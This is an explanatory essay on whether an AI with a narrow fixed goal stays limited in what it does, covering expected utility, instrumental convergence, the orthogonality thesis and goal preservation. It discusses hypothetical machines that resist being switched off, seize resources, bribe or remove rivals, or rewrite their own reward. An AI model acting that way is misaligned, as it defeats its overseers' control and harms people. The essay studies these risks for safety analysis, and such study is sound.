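# Whether a machine with a fixed set of goals is limited in what it will do

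## The question and the terms it depends on

Whether a machine with a fixed set of goals is limited in what it will do is a question in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. People who expect a limit can argue that a machine with one purpose would do nothing outside that purpose, just as a bomb doesn't.

Critics of warnings about AI have made arguments like this since at least 2010, and their opponents answer that nearly anything can be useful for a narrow goal. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "restricted" and "finite" each have several meanings and the comparison with the bomb is ambiguous. Separating these meanings requires a few terms, most of them from decision theory, the study of how to choose among options.

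### Agents, goals and actions

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, draw this as a loop in which sensors collect information from the environment and effectors (hands, wheels, a screen) act on the environment. As a first approximation, they call an action right if it makes the agent most successful, but add that someone must then decide how and when to judge success. A goal provides the standard for judging whether the agent has succeeded.

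A final goal, which many writers call a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or sub-goal, is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the person no longer needs the keys but still wants chocolate, and so phones for a chocolate pizza.

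In this example, chocolate is the final goal. Getting the keys, opening the car door and driving were instrumental goals, and they lost all their value at the news, although the person's tastes had not changed. People say "I want" for both kinds of goal, which makes the distinction easy to miss. The essay gives the example of someone who wants to save a sister's life and also wants to give her penicillin. If that person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would still want to save her but would no longer want to give her the drug.

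The available actions are everything the agent could do, physically or digitally, whether or not it has a reason to. For the person with the car keys, they also include throwing the keys into a pond, repainting the car and sitting down to knit.

A planner is a system that predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that best serve its goal. A thermostat is an agent but not a planner, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on without comparing possible futures. The person on the errand is a planner, and so is any machine relevant to this question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this ability. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the word means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an agent can be very intelligent in this sense and still have a very silly goal.

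### The rule for choosing

A planner is rarely certain what an action will lead to, so it needs some way to weigh chances against values. The standard way is expected utility. Take an action, list its possible outcomes, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability if the agent takes that action, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, U(o) is the utility of o (a number for how much the agent values it), and Σ means "sum over all outcomes". A maximiser is an agent that always takes an action with the highest sum.

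To apply the rule to the errand with invented numbers, suppose the person cares only about chocolate this evening. An evening with chocolate has a utility of 1 and an evening without it 0. Driving to the supermarket gives a 0.95 chance of chocolate, phoning for a delivery gives 0.8, and knitting gives 0. These are also the expected utilities, so a maximiser drives. After the report of the earthquake, the figure for driving falls to 0 and a maximiser phones. The report changes the agent's probability estimates but not U. Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, state the rule with the condition that the agent chooses "given its knowledge", so a maximiser with bad information can follow the rule and still get no chocolate.

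Utility and expected utility are easy to confuse because both are numbers, but utility is assigned to outcomes and expected utility to actions. An outcome here is a whole course of events, not just the moment when the goal is achieved. If giving the sister penicillin somehow led to her recovery and then to the destruction of the Earth, both events would be part of one outcome, with one utility.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking dry and unencumbered is worth 10, walking dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, against 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the umbrella goes along. Now change the three values to 8,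 4 and 2. The order of preference is the same as before, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the umbrella stays at home. Two machines could agree completely about which outcomes are better than which and still act differently. (A program that plans only for the worst case needs nothing beyond the order, as Russell and Song point out.)

The formula contains no instrumental goals. It relates actions directly to outcomes, and car keys have no utility of their own. Instrumental goals become useful when a planner has to work out the probabilities, because it saves effort to notice that having the keys generally leads to driving and to plan backwards from there. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats instrumental value as an imperfect shortcut of this kind. Someone who needs to get into a car will not tear off the door with a steam shovel,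 although that would get them in. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives a compatible definition, in which a course of action is an agent's instrumental strategy for reaching a later state if the agent chooses it because it expects the action to bring that state about. An agent's instrumental goals therefore depend on its beliefs about how the world works, and they can change while its final goals stay fixed.

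No real system applies the rule in full. A plan is a sequence of acts, and ten options at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences to score. Real planners discard most of these unexamined, and they guess and reuse old plans. Most present-day AI agents also get their behaviour from training, without a programmer writing down a U, so how well the formula describes them is partly an empirical question. The formula is still useful here because it separates the options, the predictions and the values, which people tend to confuse when they talk about a machine's goals.

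### Three meanings of "restricted"

Someone who calls a machine restricted may mean that it is *able* to do only a few things, as in the usual example of a chess program. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that an algorithm for a particular problem has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined for it. On this view, it makes no sense to suppose that a chess program with enough computing power would start looking for ways to win off the board. That seems right for a program that can only output legal chess moves. But the limit comes from the program's available actions and what it can represent, not from its goal. An engineer could give the same goal, winning at chess, to a system that can also send email and run code, and that system would have many more actions available.

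"Restricted" can also describe what the machine *values* for its own sake. Bostrom imagines an AI system with a single final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), calculating decimal places of pi indefinitely, or maximising the number of paperclips in its "future lightcone" (the whole region of space and time it could ever affect). He thinks such a system would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Its values would be about as narrow as values can be, but we can't infer from this description what it is able to do.

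Finally, "limited" can describe *conduct*, meaning what the machine actually does. Someone who could go anywhere and cares about many things, but spends the evening on the sofa, is limited only in this sense.

A goal directly sets only U, the value the machine gives to each outcome. It does not change which actions are available, and what the machine does depends on those actions and its predictions as well as on U. In the errand example, a radio report changed what the person did that evening, although U stayed the same. A flat car battery would also have changed it, by making driving unavailable. A goal can count against an action if U gives a lower value to outcomes in which the agent performs it, but then the action is part of what the goal is about. Leaving knitting out of U does not count against knitting. Its expected utility still depends on what the agent predicts it would lead to,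 and might be high, low or zero.

Anyone who argues that a machine will do only a few things because its goals are narrow needs a further premise about which actions are open to the machine and what it expects from them. Bombs don't help much in finding that premise. A bomb can only explode, values nothing, and never does anything but explode. Because it is limited in all these ways at once, we can't learn by watching it which limit keeps it from doing other things.

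### Three meanings of "a finite set of goals"

The phrase "a finite set of goals" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the machine has *few* goals, but goals are hard to count. A maximiser works from a single U, which can reflect one concern or add up fifty with different weights. Similarly, one person might list "keep the house in order" as one goal, while another might divide it into a great many.

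It can mean that the goals are about a *small part of the world*, so that U depends only on what happens there. This describes what the machine values, but it does not settle which parts of the world the machine would act on to achieve those goals.

Or it can mean that the machine can *complete* its goals. In that case, it can reach an outcome with the highest value U ever takes. Such a goal is called bounded, and the usual example is making exactly ten paperclips.

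The three properties come apart in both directions, as Bostrom's examples and two more show.

| Goal | Number of goals | Part of the world it is about | Can the machine complete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the grains of sand on Boracay | 1 | One island | Yes |
| Calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely | 1 | Hardly anything beyond the calculation | No |
| Maximise paperclips in the future lightcone | 1 | Everything within reach | Not in any practical sense |
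| Eradicate smallpox | 1 | Every country | Yes (people have done it) |
| Carry out 4,000 listed repairs to one building | 4,000 | One building | Yes |

Having only one goal does not mean that the goal is small or that it has an end. Calculating the digits of pi is a very narrow goal, but there is always another digit. A fixed goal is one that does not change over time, and it can be as large as maximizing the number of paperclips or as small as fetching some chocolate.

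### Two readings of the comparison

With these terms in hand, the comparison with the bomb turns out to contain two different claims.

The claim may be about final goals, in which case it means that a machine with one purpose will not come to value knitting for its own sake. In the formula, U gives no weight to knitting now and never will. Whether that is true depends on what could change a machine's final goals, especially whether becoming more intelligent would change them. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, bears on this part of the dispute.

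Or the claim may be that the machine will never use knitting as a means to something else. That depends on whether a plan that includes knitting ever has the highest expected utility, which can happen without any change to U. Whether it does depends on what the machine values, what else it can do, and what it predicts. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same sub-goals, is a thesis about means.

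The answers may differ. The person on the errand picked up the car keys without ever coming to value them for their own sake. Conversely, a machine might acquire a final goal of knitting but never knit because it has no arms or yarn. To tell which claim had failed, an observer who saw a machine knitting would also have to find out whether it stops once knitting is no longer useful for anything else, as the person put back the keys.

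## The argument that a narrow goal leaves other actions undone

In full, the argument behind the comparison with the bomb runs like this:

1. A machine acts only to achieve its final goals, and being intelligent does not give it any new ones.
2. Its final goals are about a small part of the world.
3. Every action costs something, such as time, electricity or material.
4. Actions that are not about that part of the world do nothing for the goals.
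5. So the machine performs no such actions.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true of a maximiser. The claim that unrelated actions do nothing for the goals is the easiest to leave out, because it hardly seems worth mentioning in the example of a bomb and a pair of knitting needles.

The argument is strongest as a request for an explanation. Anyone who predicts that a machine built to make paperclips will take up neuroscience should explain how neuroscience would help it make paperclips. Until they do, the sensible guess is that the machine will keep to work with an obvious link to paperclips, such as handling wire. The argument doesn't have to cover every possible case. It also doesn't depend on the machine being weak or kind, and if anything a more intelligent machine should waste less effort on irrelevant things.

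### An exchange from 2010

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, pressed this request in a long discussion in late 2010, amid a dispute about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn whatever a human can. It believed that anyone who built one without a provably safe design would very likely bring about the end of humanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered on 29 October, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), that the reasoning made sense given its premises, which Goertzel did not accept.

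Kruel had already questioned the institute in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post that drew more than 500 comments. He published the new post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, three days after Goertzel's piece. In it, he mostly asks the institute for the probabilities and calculations that had led it to put safe AI ahead of other dangers. He also asks how likely an "abulic" AI is, compared with a friendly or an unfriendly one. Abulia is the loss of the ability to make decisions or act independently, so an abulic machine would mostly do nothing. The case for expecting such machines came in the comments.

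### Where a machine's wants would come from

Kruel started from the claim that being intelligent does not make something want anything. If an intelligent alien were found living in California, nobody could infer that it wanted to take over America. Humans also have drives inherited from evolution that a machine would lack. A person whose boss asks them to optimise something might muse about turning planets into computers, but a machine would not care to do so unless someone had made it care.

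Kruel's opponents had little reason to dispute that intelligence alone gives a machine no goals, because warnings about narrow-goal machines usually rely on a similar claim, the orthogonality thesis. One commenter pointed out that a machine without goals would do nothing, and so would show no sign of intelligence. The same commenter expected any organisation that could afford to build an AGI to build it for some purpose. That seems right, so the dispute is about machines that already have a goal.

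Kruel asked why even those machines would do anything that nobody had told them to do. One commenter gave the usual reply, that self-improvement helps with most final goals, so nobody needs to request it. Another mentioned chess programs, which are given the goal of winning and plan their own moves, including ones that no programmer told them to play.

Kruel objected that pursuing a goal in this way isn't naturally rational. Someone who wants to lose weight does not consider moving to a place with too little food. But people who want to lose weight also want to keep their jobs, see their friends and not go hungry, all of which count against moving. If U depended only on body weight, the person would score the move like any other plan. It might score lower than a diet, but only if the person could stick to the diet.

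Kruel also suspected that the other side, in expecting a machine to protect itself against being switched off, was assuming it would feel something like fear. A commenter answered that the machine needs only a goal and the ability to model possible futures, since a planner gives low scores to futures that go badly for its goal.

### Indifference to people and to expansion

People who warn about AI often stress that a dangerous machine need not hate anyone and might simply not care about people. Kruel applied the same reasoning to expansion. If a machine cares about people only when someone has built it to, then presumably it also cares about expanding only when someone has built it to. A machine that cares about neither should do nothing about either. Kruel asked why nobody expected passivity, which seems the natural result of not caring.

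The reply was that the machine would do harm because it cared more about something else. This is correct but brief, and the formula for expected utility helps explain it. A machine is indifferent to something if U gives the same value to any two outcomes that differ only in that respect. A paperclip machine is indifferent in this sense to both the number of computers it owns and the people next door, so Kruel was right that its values treat the two alike.

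But real plans seldom differ in only one respect. Suppose a second computer would raise the machine's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.92. The machine has a reason to get the computer, even though it places no value on computers. It may also have a reason to get the neighbours out of the way, or to leave them in peace if annoying them would lower its chances. We therefore can't infer from equal indifference in U whether the machine will treat the two alike in practice.

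A maximiser scores doing nothing like any other action and chooses it only if no other action scores higher. An engineer could build a machine that stays idle unless there is a strong reason to act, and such a machine might well be safer, but its restraint would come from that design decision, not from its narrow goal.

### Precise goals and missing limits

Kruel also made a more practical objection, that a machine can improve itself only if it can tell better from worse, which requires an exact description of what it is supposed to produce. For a machine that makes plastic paperclips, the description has to include what a paperclip looks like and that extreme heat ruins one. Kruel could not see how engineers might specify all this and then fail to add a limit on space, time or resources.

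In reply, one commenter agreed that limits of this sort were unlikely to be the problem. The commenter thought the difficulty was getting every part of the specification and the program that carries it out exactly right, and keeping both right while the machine modified itself. Another thought that engineers could easily write down the goal of maximising paperclips, but that nobody could properly describe the goal of increasing human welfare without doing anything bad. This commenter thought engineers would include limits, but that the limits would have loopholes.

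Describing a goal precisely also does not necessarily limit how a machine pursues it. A detailed description of a paperclip determines which objects count as paperclips, but even a 400-page description could leave out how much electricity the machine may use. Kruel remarked that a machine for making paperclips shouldn't produce shoes. Shoes would not count towards its total, but the description of a paperclip doesn't determine whether the machine would make them to pay for wire.

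The machine also doesn't need a separate definition of "improvement". In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss a similar objection from some sceptics, that self-improvement has no single feature to optimise. Their answer relies partly on expected utility. A change to the machine counts as an improvement if the machine predicts it will achieve more of its goal afterwards. Kruel's exact description of a paperclip would be enough to judge this.

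Two of Kruel's examples concern knowledge. A machine with the goal of making humans happy would have to learn what humans and happiness are, and would surely learn in the process that people don't want to become broccoli. Similarly, a machine that learned to beat every human driver in Formula 1 would surely notice that the sport has rules. The commenters agreed that the machine would know these things. But in the formula, learning changes the probabilities, not U. Knowing a rule affects what the machine does if U counts breaking the rule as bad, or if breaking it would get the machine disqualified. One commenter imagined a machine that obeys every rule of the race, buys the other teams and fires their good drivers.

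This reply answers the idea that a machine would pick up our limits just by understanding us. It is weaker against Kruel's suggestion that engineers could build the limits in, because an instruction such as "Follow the rules and stop once you have beaten the record" is not hard to write.

### How often everything would work except the stopping

Kruel also argued that building a machine that can improve itself to a superhuman level is extremely hard, while telling it when to stop looks easy by comparison. Most projects should therefore fail at the hard part and produce machines that are slow, biased or idle. Very few would produce one that does everything perfectly except stop, which Kruel compared to a chess program that beats every human but overheats its processors because the programmers forgot to limit it.

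An example with invented numbers shows that this argument is partly right. Suppose a machine has twenty parts, nineteen that make it capable and one that makes it stop, and engineers get each part right nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all nineteen work is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, so more than 86 per cent of projects never produce a capable machine. The chance that all nineteen work and the stopping part fails is a tenth of 0.135, or about 0.014. Only about one project in 74 therefore produces what worried Kruel's opponents, a capable machine that does not stop. Among the capable machines, however, one in ten has this fault.

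Which figure applies depends on what engineers do with their failures. If a machine sits idle, its makers will notice and either fix it or start again. They may not notice a missing limit until the machine is capable enough for the limit to matter. Over many attempts, the share of capable machines rises, and one in ten becomes the relevant figure. Kruel could fairly reply that the stopping part is easier than the rest, so engineers would get it wrong one time in a hundred. One commenter gave a similar estimate. The commenter thought nobody could realistically be more than 95 to 99 per cent confident in such a machine's goals, and that this was not enough when an error might mean extinction.

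Other commenters drew on experience with ordinary software, which often does its job while using too much memory or requiring too many permissions. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory it has reserved, are a major cause of security failures. They persist because the programs that contain them work well enough for companies to release. This is good evidence that a machine can succeed at its main task while failing to stay within its limits, but weaker evidence of how often that would happen if its makers were paying attention to the danger.

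Kruel's only observational evidence was that we see no traces in the night sky of machines spreading without limit. We might expect to see such traces if other civilisations exist and their machines tend to spread this way. But we would also see none if there were no other civilisations, so the lack of traces is weak evidence about how machines behave unless we already know that there are other civilisations to build them.

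Kruel never claimed the risk was negligible, and even donated to the SIAI. Late in the discussion, Kruel accepted that a machine that already had goals, planning and foresight would be risky, and attributed much of the disagreement to a weaker definition of AGI that included systems with only the potential to learn. Kruel expected the more dangerous machines to take a very long time to develop. AI agents that plan over many steps are now ordinary products, so this part of the argument is less reassuring than it was in 2010.

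Between 2011 and 2013, Kruel questioned a series of researchers about AI risk. The latest set of questions, which Gyrodiot (2020) reproduces in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, covers when human-level AI will arrive, how fast it might improve itself and how likely it is to cause human extinction, but not whether a narrow goal would hold a machine back. One interviewee, the computer scientist Michael Littman, regarded self-improving machines as far from the core direction of AI, according to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy. Their survey also discusses the general form of Kruel's point about probability, that a catastrophe requires a long chain of conditions, any of which could fail. They answer that AI already does harm, which is true but doesn't tell us how likely the long chain is.

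One commenter under Kruel's post noticed that the two sides had different machines in mind. Kruel imagined a machine that would finish a task, then display a prompt and wait. His critics imagined one that keeps maximising a quantity for as long as it exists. This explains much of the misunderstanding, since "why would it do more than necessary?" is a sensible question about a task but an odd one about a quantity with no upper limit. But the difference mainly affects when the machine stops. A machine with a task still has to choose how to carry it out, and the argument about narrow goals is supposed to apply to those choices too.

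### What a maximiser leaves undone

The core of the argument survives all this. Let p be a plan and let p + k be the same plan with some knitting added. If the machine expects the knitting to do nothing for its goal except use up resources that would have helped, then

EU(p + k) = EU(p) − c

where c is the expected utility that the machine loses by spending those resources, and c is greater than zero. The plan without knitting scores higher, so a maximiser never chooses the plan with it. This holds for any goal and any level of intelligence.

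For example, a delivery robot might have the single goal of getting a parcel to its address by noon. Its chance of arriving in time is 0.95 if it drives straight there and 0.91 if it stops to knit for twenty minutes, so it drives straight there. But a maximiser avoids only actions that it expects to be useless, so the robot might still stop if it falsely believed that knitting would help.

To be ruled out, the action must also hinder the goal at least slightly. If the robot must wait an hour for a ferry, and has a spare arm and some yarn with no other use, then knitting and not knitting have the same expected utility and the rule permits either. Such ties must be rare, because nearly every action uses a little power or causes a little wear.

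The result does not extend to a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose outcome meets a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the robot would accept both plans, and it might arrive at 11.58 with half a scarf. This is a slight problem for anyone who hopes to get restraint from narrow goals, because the guarantee against pointless activity covers maximizers but not satisficers.

### Actions outside the goal's subject

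The calculation about knitting depends on the robot expecting no benefit from knitting, not on its goal being about parcels and knitting being about wool. We need the further premise that actions outside the goal's subject are useless to get from "the machine leaves useless actions undone" to "the machine leaves everything outside its subject undone".

Whether an action is about a goal is a separate question from whether it helps achieve it. A paperclip machine that bends a clip and straightens it again is working only with paperclips, but it ends up with no more of them than before. Paying its electricity bill isn't about paperclips, but the machine needs electricity to make them.

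The LessWrong definition page *terminal vs instrumental* describes reality as a huge web of events linked by cause and effect. Final value usually belongs to a single event in the web, and a narrow goal gives value to very few events. The causes of those events can be anywhere in the web, but the premise amounts to the claim that none of them lies outside the goal's subject, or at least none that the machine could usefully influence.

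Some machines with a narrow goal do leave other actions undone, including the bomb and the chess program that can only output legal moves. A machine with many available actions would too, if it could already achieve its goal so reliably and easily that outside help wasn't worth the trouble. But to tell whether this is true of a particular machine, we have to look at what it can do and how its surroundings work.

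Kruel came closest to defending the premise by arguing that it is extremely hard to build a machine that can plan and judge which steps would help it reach its goal. A machine that cannot predict how an action outside its narrow task would help won't take the action for that reason. But this restraint comes from a lack of foresight, so it would weaken as engineers made the machine better at prediction, even if they never changed its goal.

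It is much easier to accept a weaker premise, that nearly everything a machine could do at any given moment is useless to it. Someone leaving for the supermarket, for example, gains nothing by throwing the car keys into a pond. A maximiser will therefore leave almost all of its available actions undone, whether its goals are narrow or broad. Most machines probably wouldn't knit, but we conclude this from what we know about the uses of knitting, and we would have to consider the uses of electricity, money and computers separately.

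## Whether the machine would take up new final goals

The argument about narrow goals starts from the premise that intelligence does not give a machine any new final goals. Kruel and most people who warn about AI accepted this premise, but several philosophers doubt it. They think that a machine clever enough to take over the world might also be clever enough to notice that paperclips aren't very important, and would then want something else. If they are right, a machine's goals might not stay narrow as engineers made it more intelligent, and the comparison with the bomb would fail regardless of what knitting is useful for.

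### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom defends the premise as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds that giving a very intelligent machine the goal its designers want might still be hard.

One objection is that a machine that was intelligent enough would discover moral truths, and that knowing them would move it to act. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom argues that the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs.

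Bostrom also allows that some goals may be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain like anyone else, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine's skill at planning matters more than whether its goals are rational when we predict what it could do to the world.

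In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from two kinds. He thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

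Armstrong argues for this in three steps, beginning with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI is a mathematical design for an ideal agent that would pursue any reward signal plugged into it, though no computer could run it. An agent like this, with unlimited resources, could try to design a machine that would run in our world and serve the same goal. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible must also think that a highly motivated human society would fail to build one, even with a million years and huge resources.

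Armstrong next considers machines about as capable as people. In some designs, U is a separate component that programmers could replace. For other designs, he notes that human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and argues that if we can build human-level machines at all, we can probably give them goals like these. He also suggests combining two programs, one of which sets a measurable target and punishes the other for missing it, as a gunman can make a hostage work hard at almost anything.

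Finally, Armstrong argues that if all superhuman machines ended up with the same few goals, designers who knew about this tendency and tried to prevent it would always fail. It would also be impossible to build an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. This is because we could connect an oracle to an ordinary machine with any goal. The ordinary machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each option and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two machines would be a superintelligent agent with that goal.

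I think the oracle argument is the best of these, because it uses only prediction and choice, which any planner needs. It makes a good case that superintelligent machines with odd goals are possible. It is weaker evidence about the machines we will get, because real designers use particular methods and aim at a small range of goals. Armstrong does not claim to have proved his thesis for machines that people could build. He draws the practical lesson that designers can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies the same lesson to trained systems: training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or have any other particular final goal.

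### The bomb and the chess computer again

Armstrong gives two examples much like the bomb and its knitting. He says nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

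Kruel used the knitting argument to argue that a dangerous machine was less likely. Armstrong uses it here to argue that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind. Anyone who expects a bomb never to take up knitting should, for the same reason, expect it never to take up pacifism. At the top of an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong explains that he is arguing against the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality".

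Neither example covers what a machine might do as a means to its final goal. A chess computer that could send email and spend money might well feed the hungry if a charitable sponsor gave it faster processors in return, but it would stop when the sponsor stopped providing them.

### Why a planner would keep its goals

The argument so far shows that a very intelligent machine could have a narrow goal, but not that a machine which started with one would keep it. A separate argument that it would keep its goal is that a planner judges every option, including changing its goals, by the goals it has now.

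Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It needs a criterion for deciding which goal is better, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. In the formula,

EU(switch) = Σ P(o | switch) × U(o)

Adopting a new final goal would change how the machine acts, and so the probabilities of different outcomes, but the machine scores those outcomes with its present utility function, U. If U measures paperclips made, switching to thumbtacks gets a low score because the machine would then make fewer paperclips. The switch would score highly under the new utility function, but the machine doesn't have that function when it decides.

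Whether a machine would take up new final goals depends on how it plans. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. In the paper's model, the agent adds up its utility over time, giving each step a fixed fraction of the previous step's weight. If the fraction is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

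Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 if it goes on playing, for a total of 6. If it types the command, it will stop trying to win and its average reward will fall to 0.1, for a total of 1. An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time expects 10 from typing the command and 6 from playing on, so it types the command. An agent that uses its present utility function compares 1 with 6 and goes on playing chess.

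Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless to its goal if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its present utility function. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects might wreck its goal by accident. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its goal. The argument covers only changes that the machine chooses, and its developers can retrain it regardless of its preferences unless it can stop them.

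Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational. Rationality about means requires an agent to pursue the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue one it still has. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but a maximiser follows a stricter rule. Before dropping a goal, it uses that goal to score the option of dropping it, and normally finds another option that scores higher. The objection matters more for agents that merely avoid being irrational.

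### When a planner would change them

Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its final goals. If others can inspect its goals, they may refuse to make a deal until keeping its promises is one of them. Others may also care what its goals are, and reward or threaten it accordingly. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. If part of its utility function takes a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may delete that part.

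In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagines that a more powerful AI, which cares only about ecosystems, captures a paperclip machine. The captor threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the machine adopts the captor's goal. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap as large as Mount Kebnekaise, containing 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

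Even a perfect maximiser could come to value knitting for its own sake, for example if the only supplier of the wire it needed dealt exclusively with sincere knitters. It would adopt the new goal because doing so served the old one, which happens only in unusual circumstances. Becoming more intelligent would not be enough to make a machine adopt a new final goal.

### Whether general intelligence includes judging goals

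The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses (*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021). As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the sort that people have and that includes thinking about what to aim for. They accept the second if it means only instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving a given goal. But the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in both premises.

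Müller and Cannon question whether the argument could work with instrumental intelligence alone. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. According to the usual warnings, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Yet it supposedly couldn't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the machine can think about banks and power supplies, they see no reason why it can't also think about whether its goal is worth pursuing.

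Häggström replies that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought that a human can, but wouldn't necessarily conclude that it's true. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. The machine could also consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means games of Go won, the thought is false, because the number of wins stays the same. If utility means something else, such as obedience to the Ten Commandments, the machine might agree that killing everyone would break them and still not care.

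I think Häggström is right that being able to reflect on a goal is different from having a reason to give it up. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports this. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general needs a broader kind of thinking, but revises only the means, and winning the war remains the goal throughout.

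The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and choose a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals of this kind, which is part of what he was defending.

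The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but doesn't rule it out. Even if it did hold, humans wouldn't necessarily be safe, since Müller and Cannon themselves mention that a superintelligent machine might conclude that human extinction was the ethically best outcome.

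Unless that demanding requirement is met, Armstrong's oracle connected to a simple chooser still looks possible, and nothing in it would replace its goal. Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger for machines that reason about their aims as people do. Engineers might build such machines, and their conclusions may depend on the goals they started with. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there could be several sets of goals on which reflective machines would settle. If so, designers would need to start a machine with goals close enough to a good set.

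### Goals that a machine has to interpret or learn

People sometimes change what they care about. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't like children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. A common explanation is that evolution left humans with messy goals, a problem that a properly programmed machine would not have. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig accepts part of this explanation but argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could still revise its final goal, because the goal depends on that understanding.

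One way a machine's final goal could change is through a change in what the goal means. Engineers might try to avoid ambiguity by describing a paperclip in exact measurements, but even the definition of a metre relies on light, vacuum and seconds, and therefore on a scientific theory. If that theory turned out to be wrong, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or abandon it as meaningless. We would be in a similar position if someone from the eighteenth century had told us to collect phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning materials released.

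This is a problem for the idea of a fixed goal, and the proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't remove it, because their utility functions assign values to sequences of actions and observations, so their agent never has to decide what a paperclip is. But reinterpreting a goal is different from gaining a new one. A machine that rethinks what counts as a paperclip might do something its makers never expected, but it would be odd for it to adopt an unrelated goal such as knitting.

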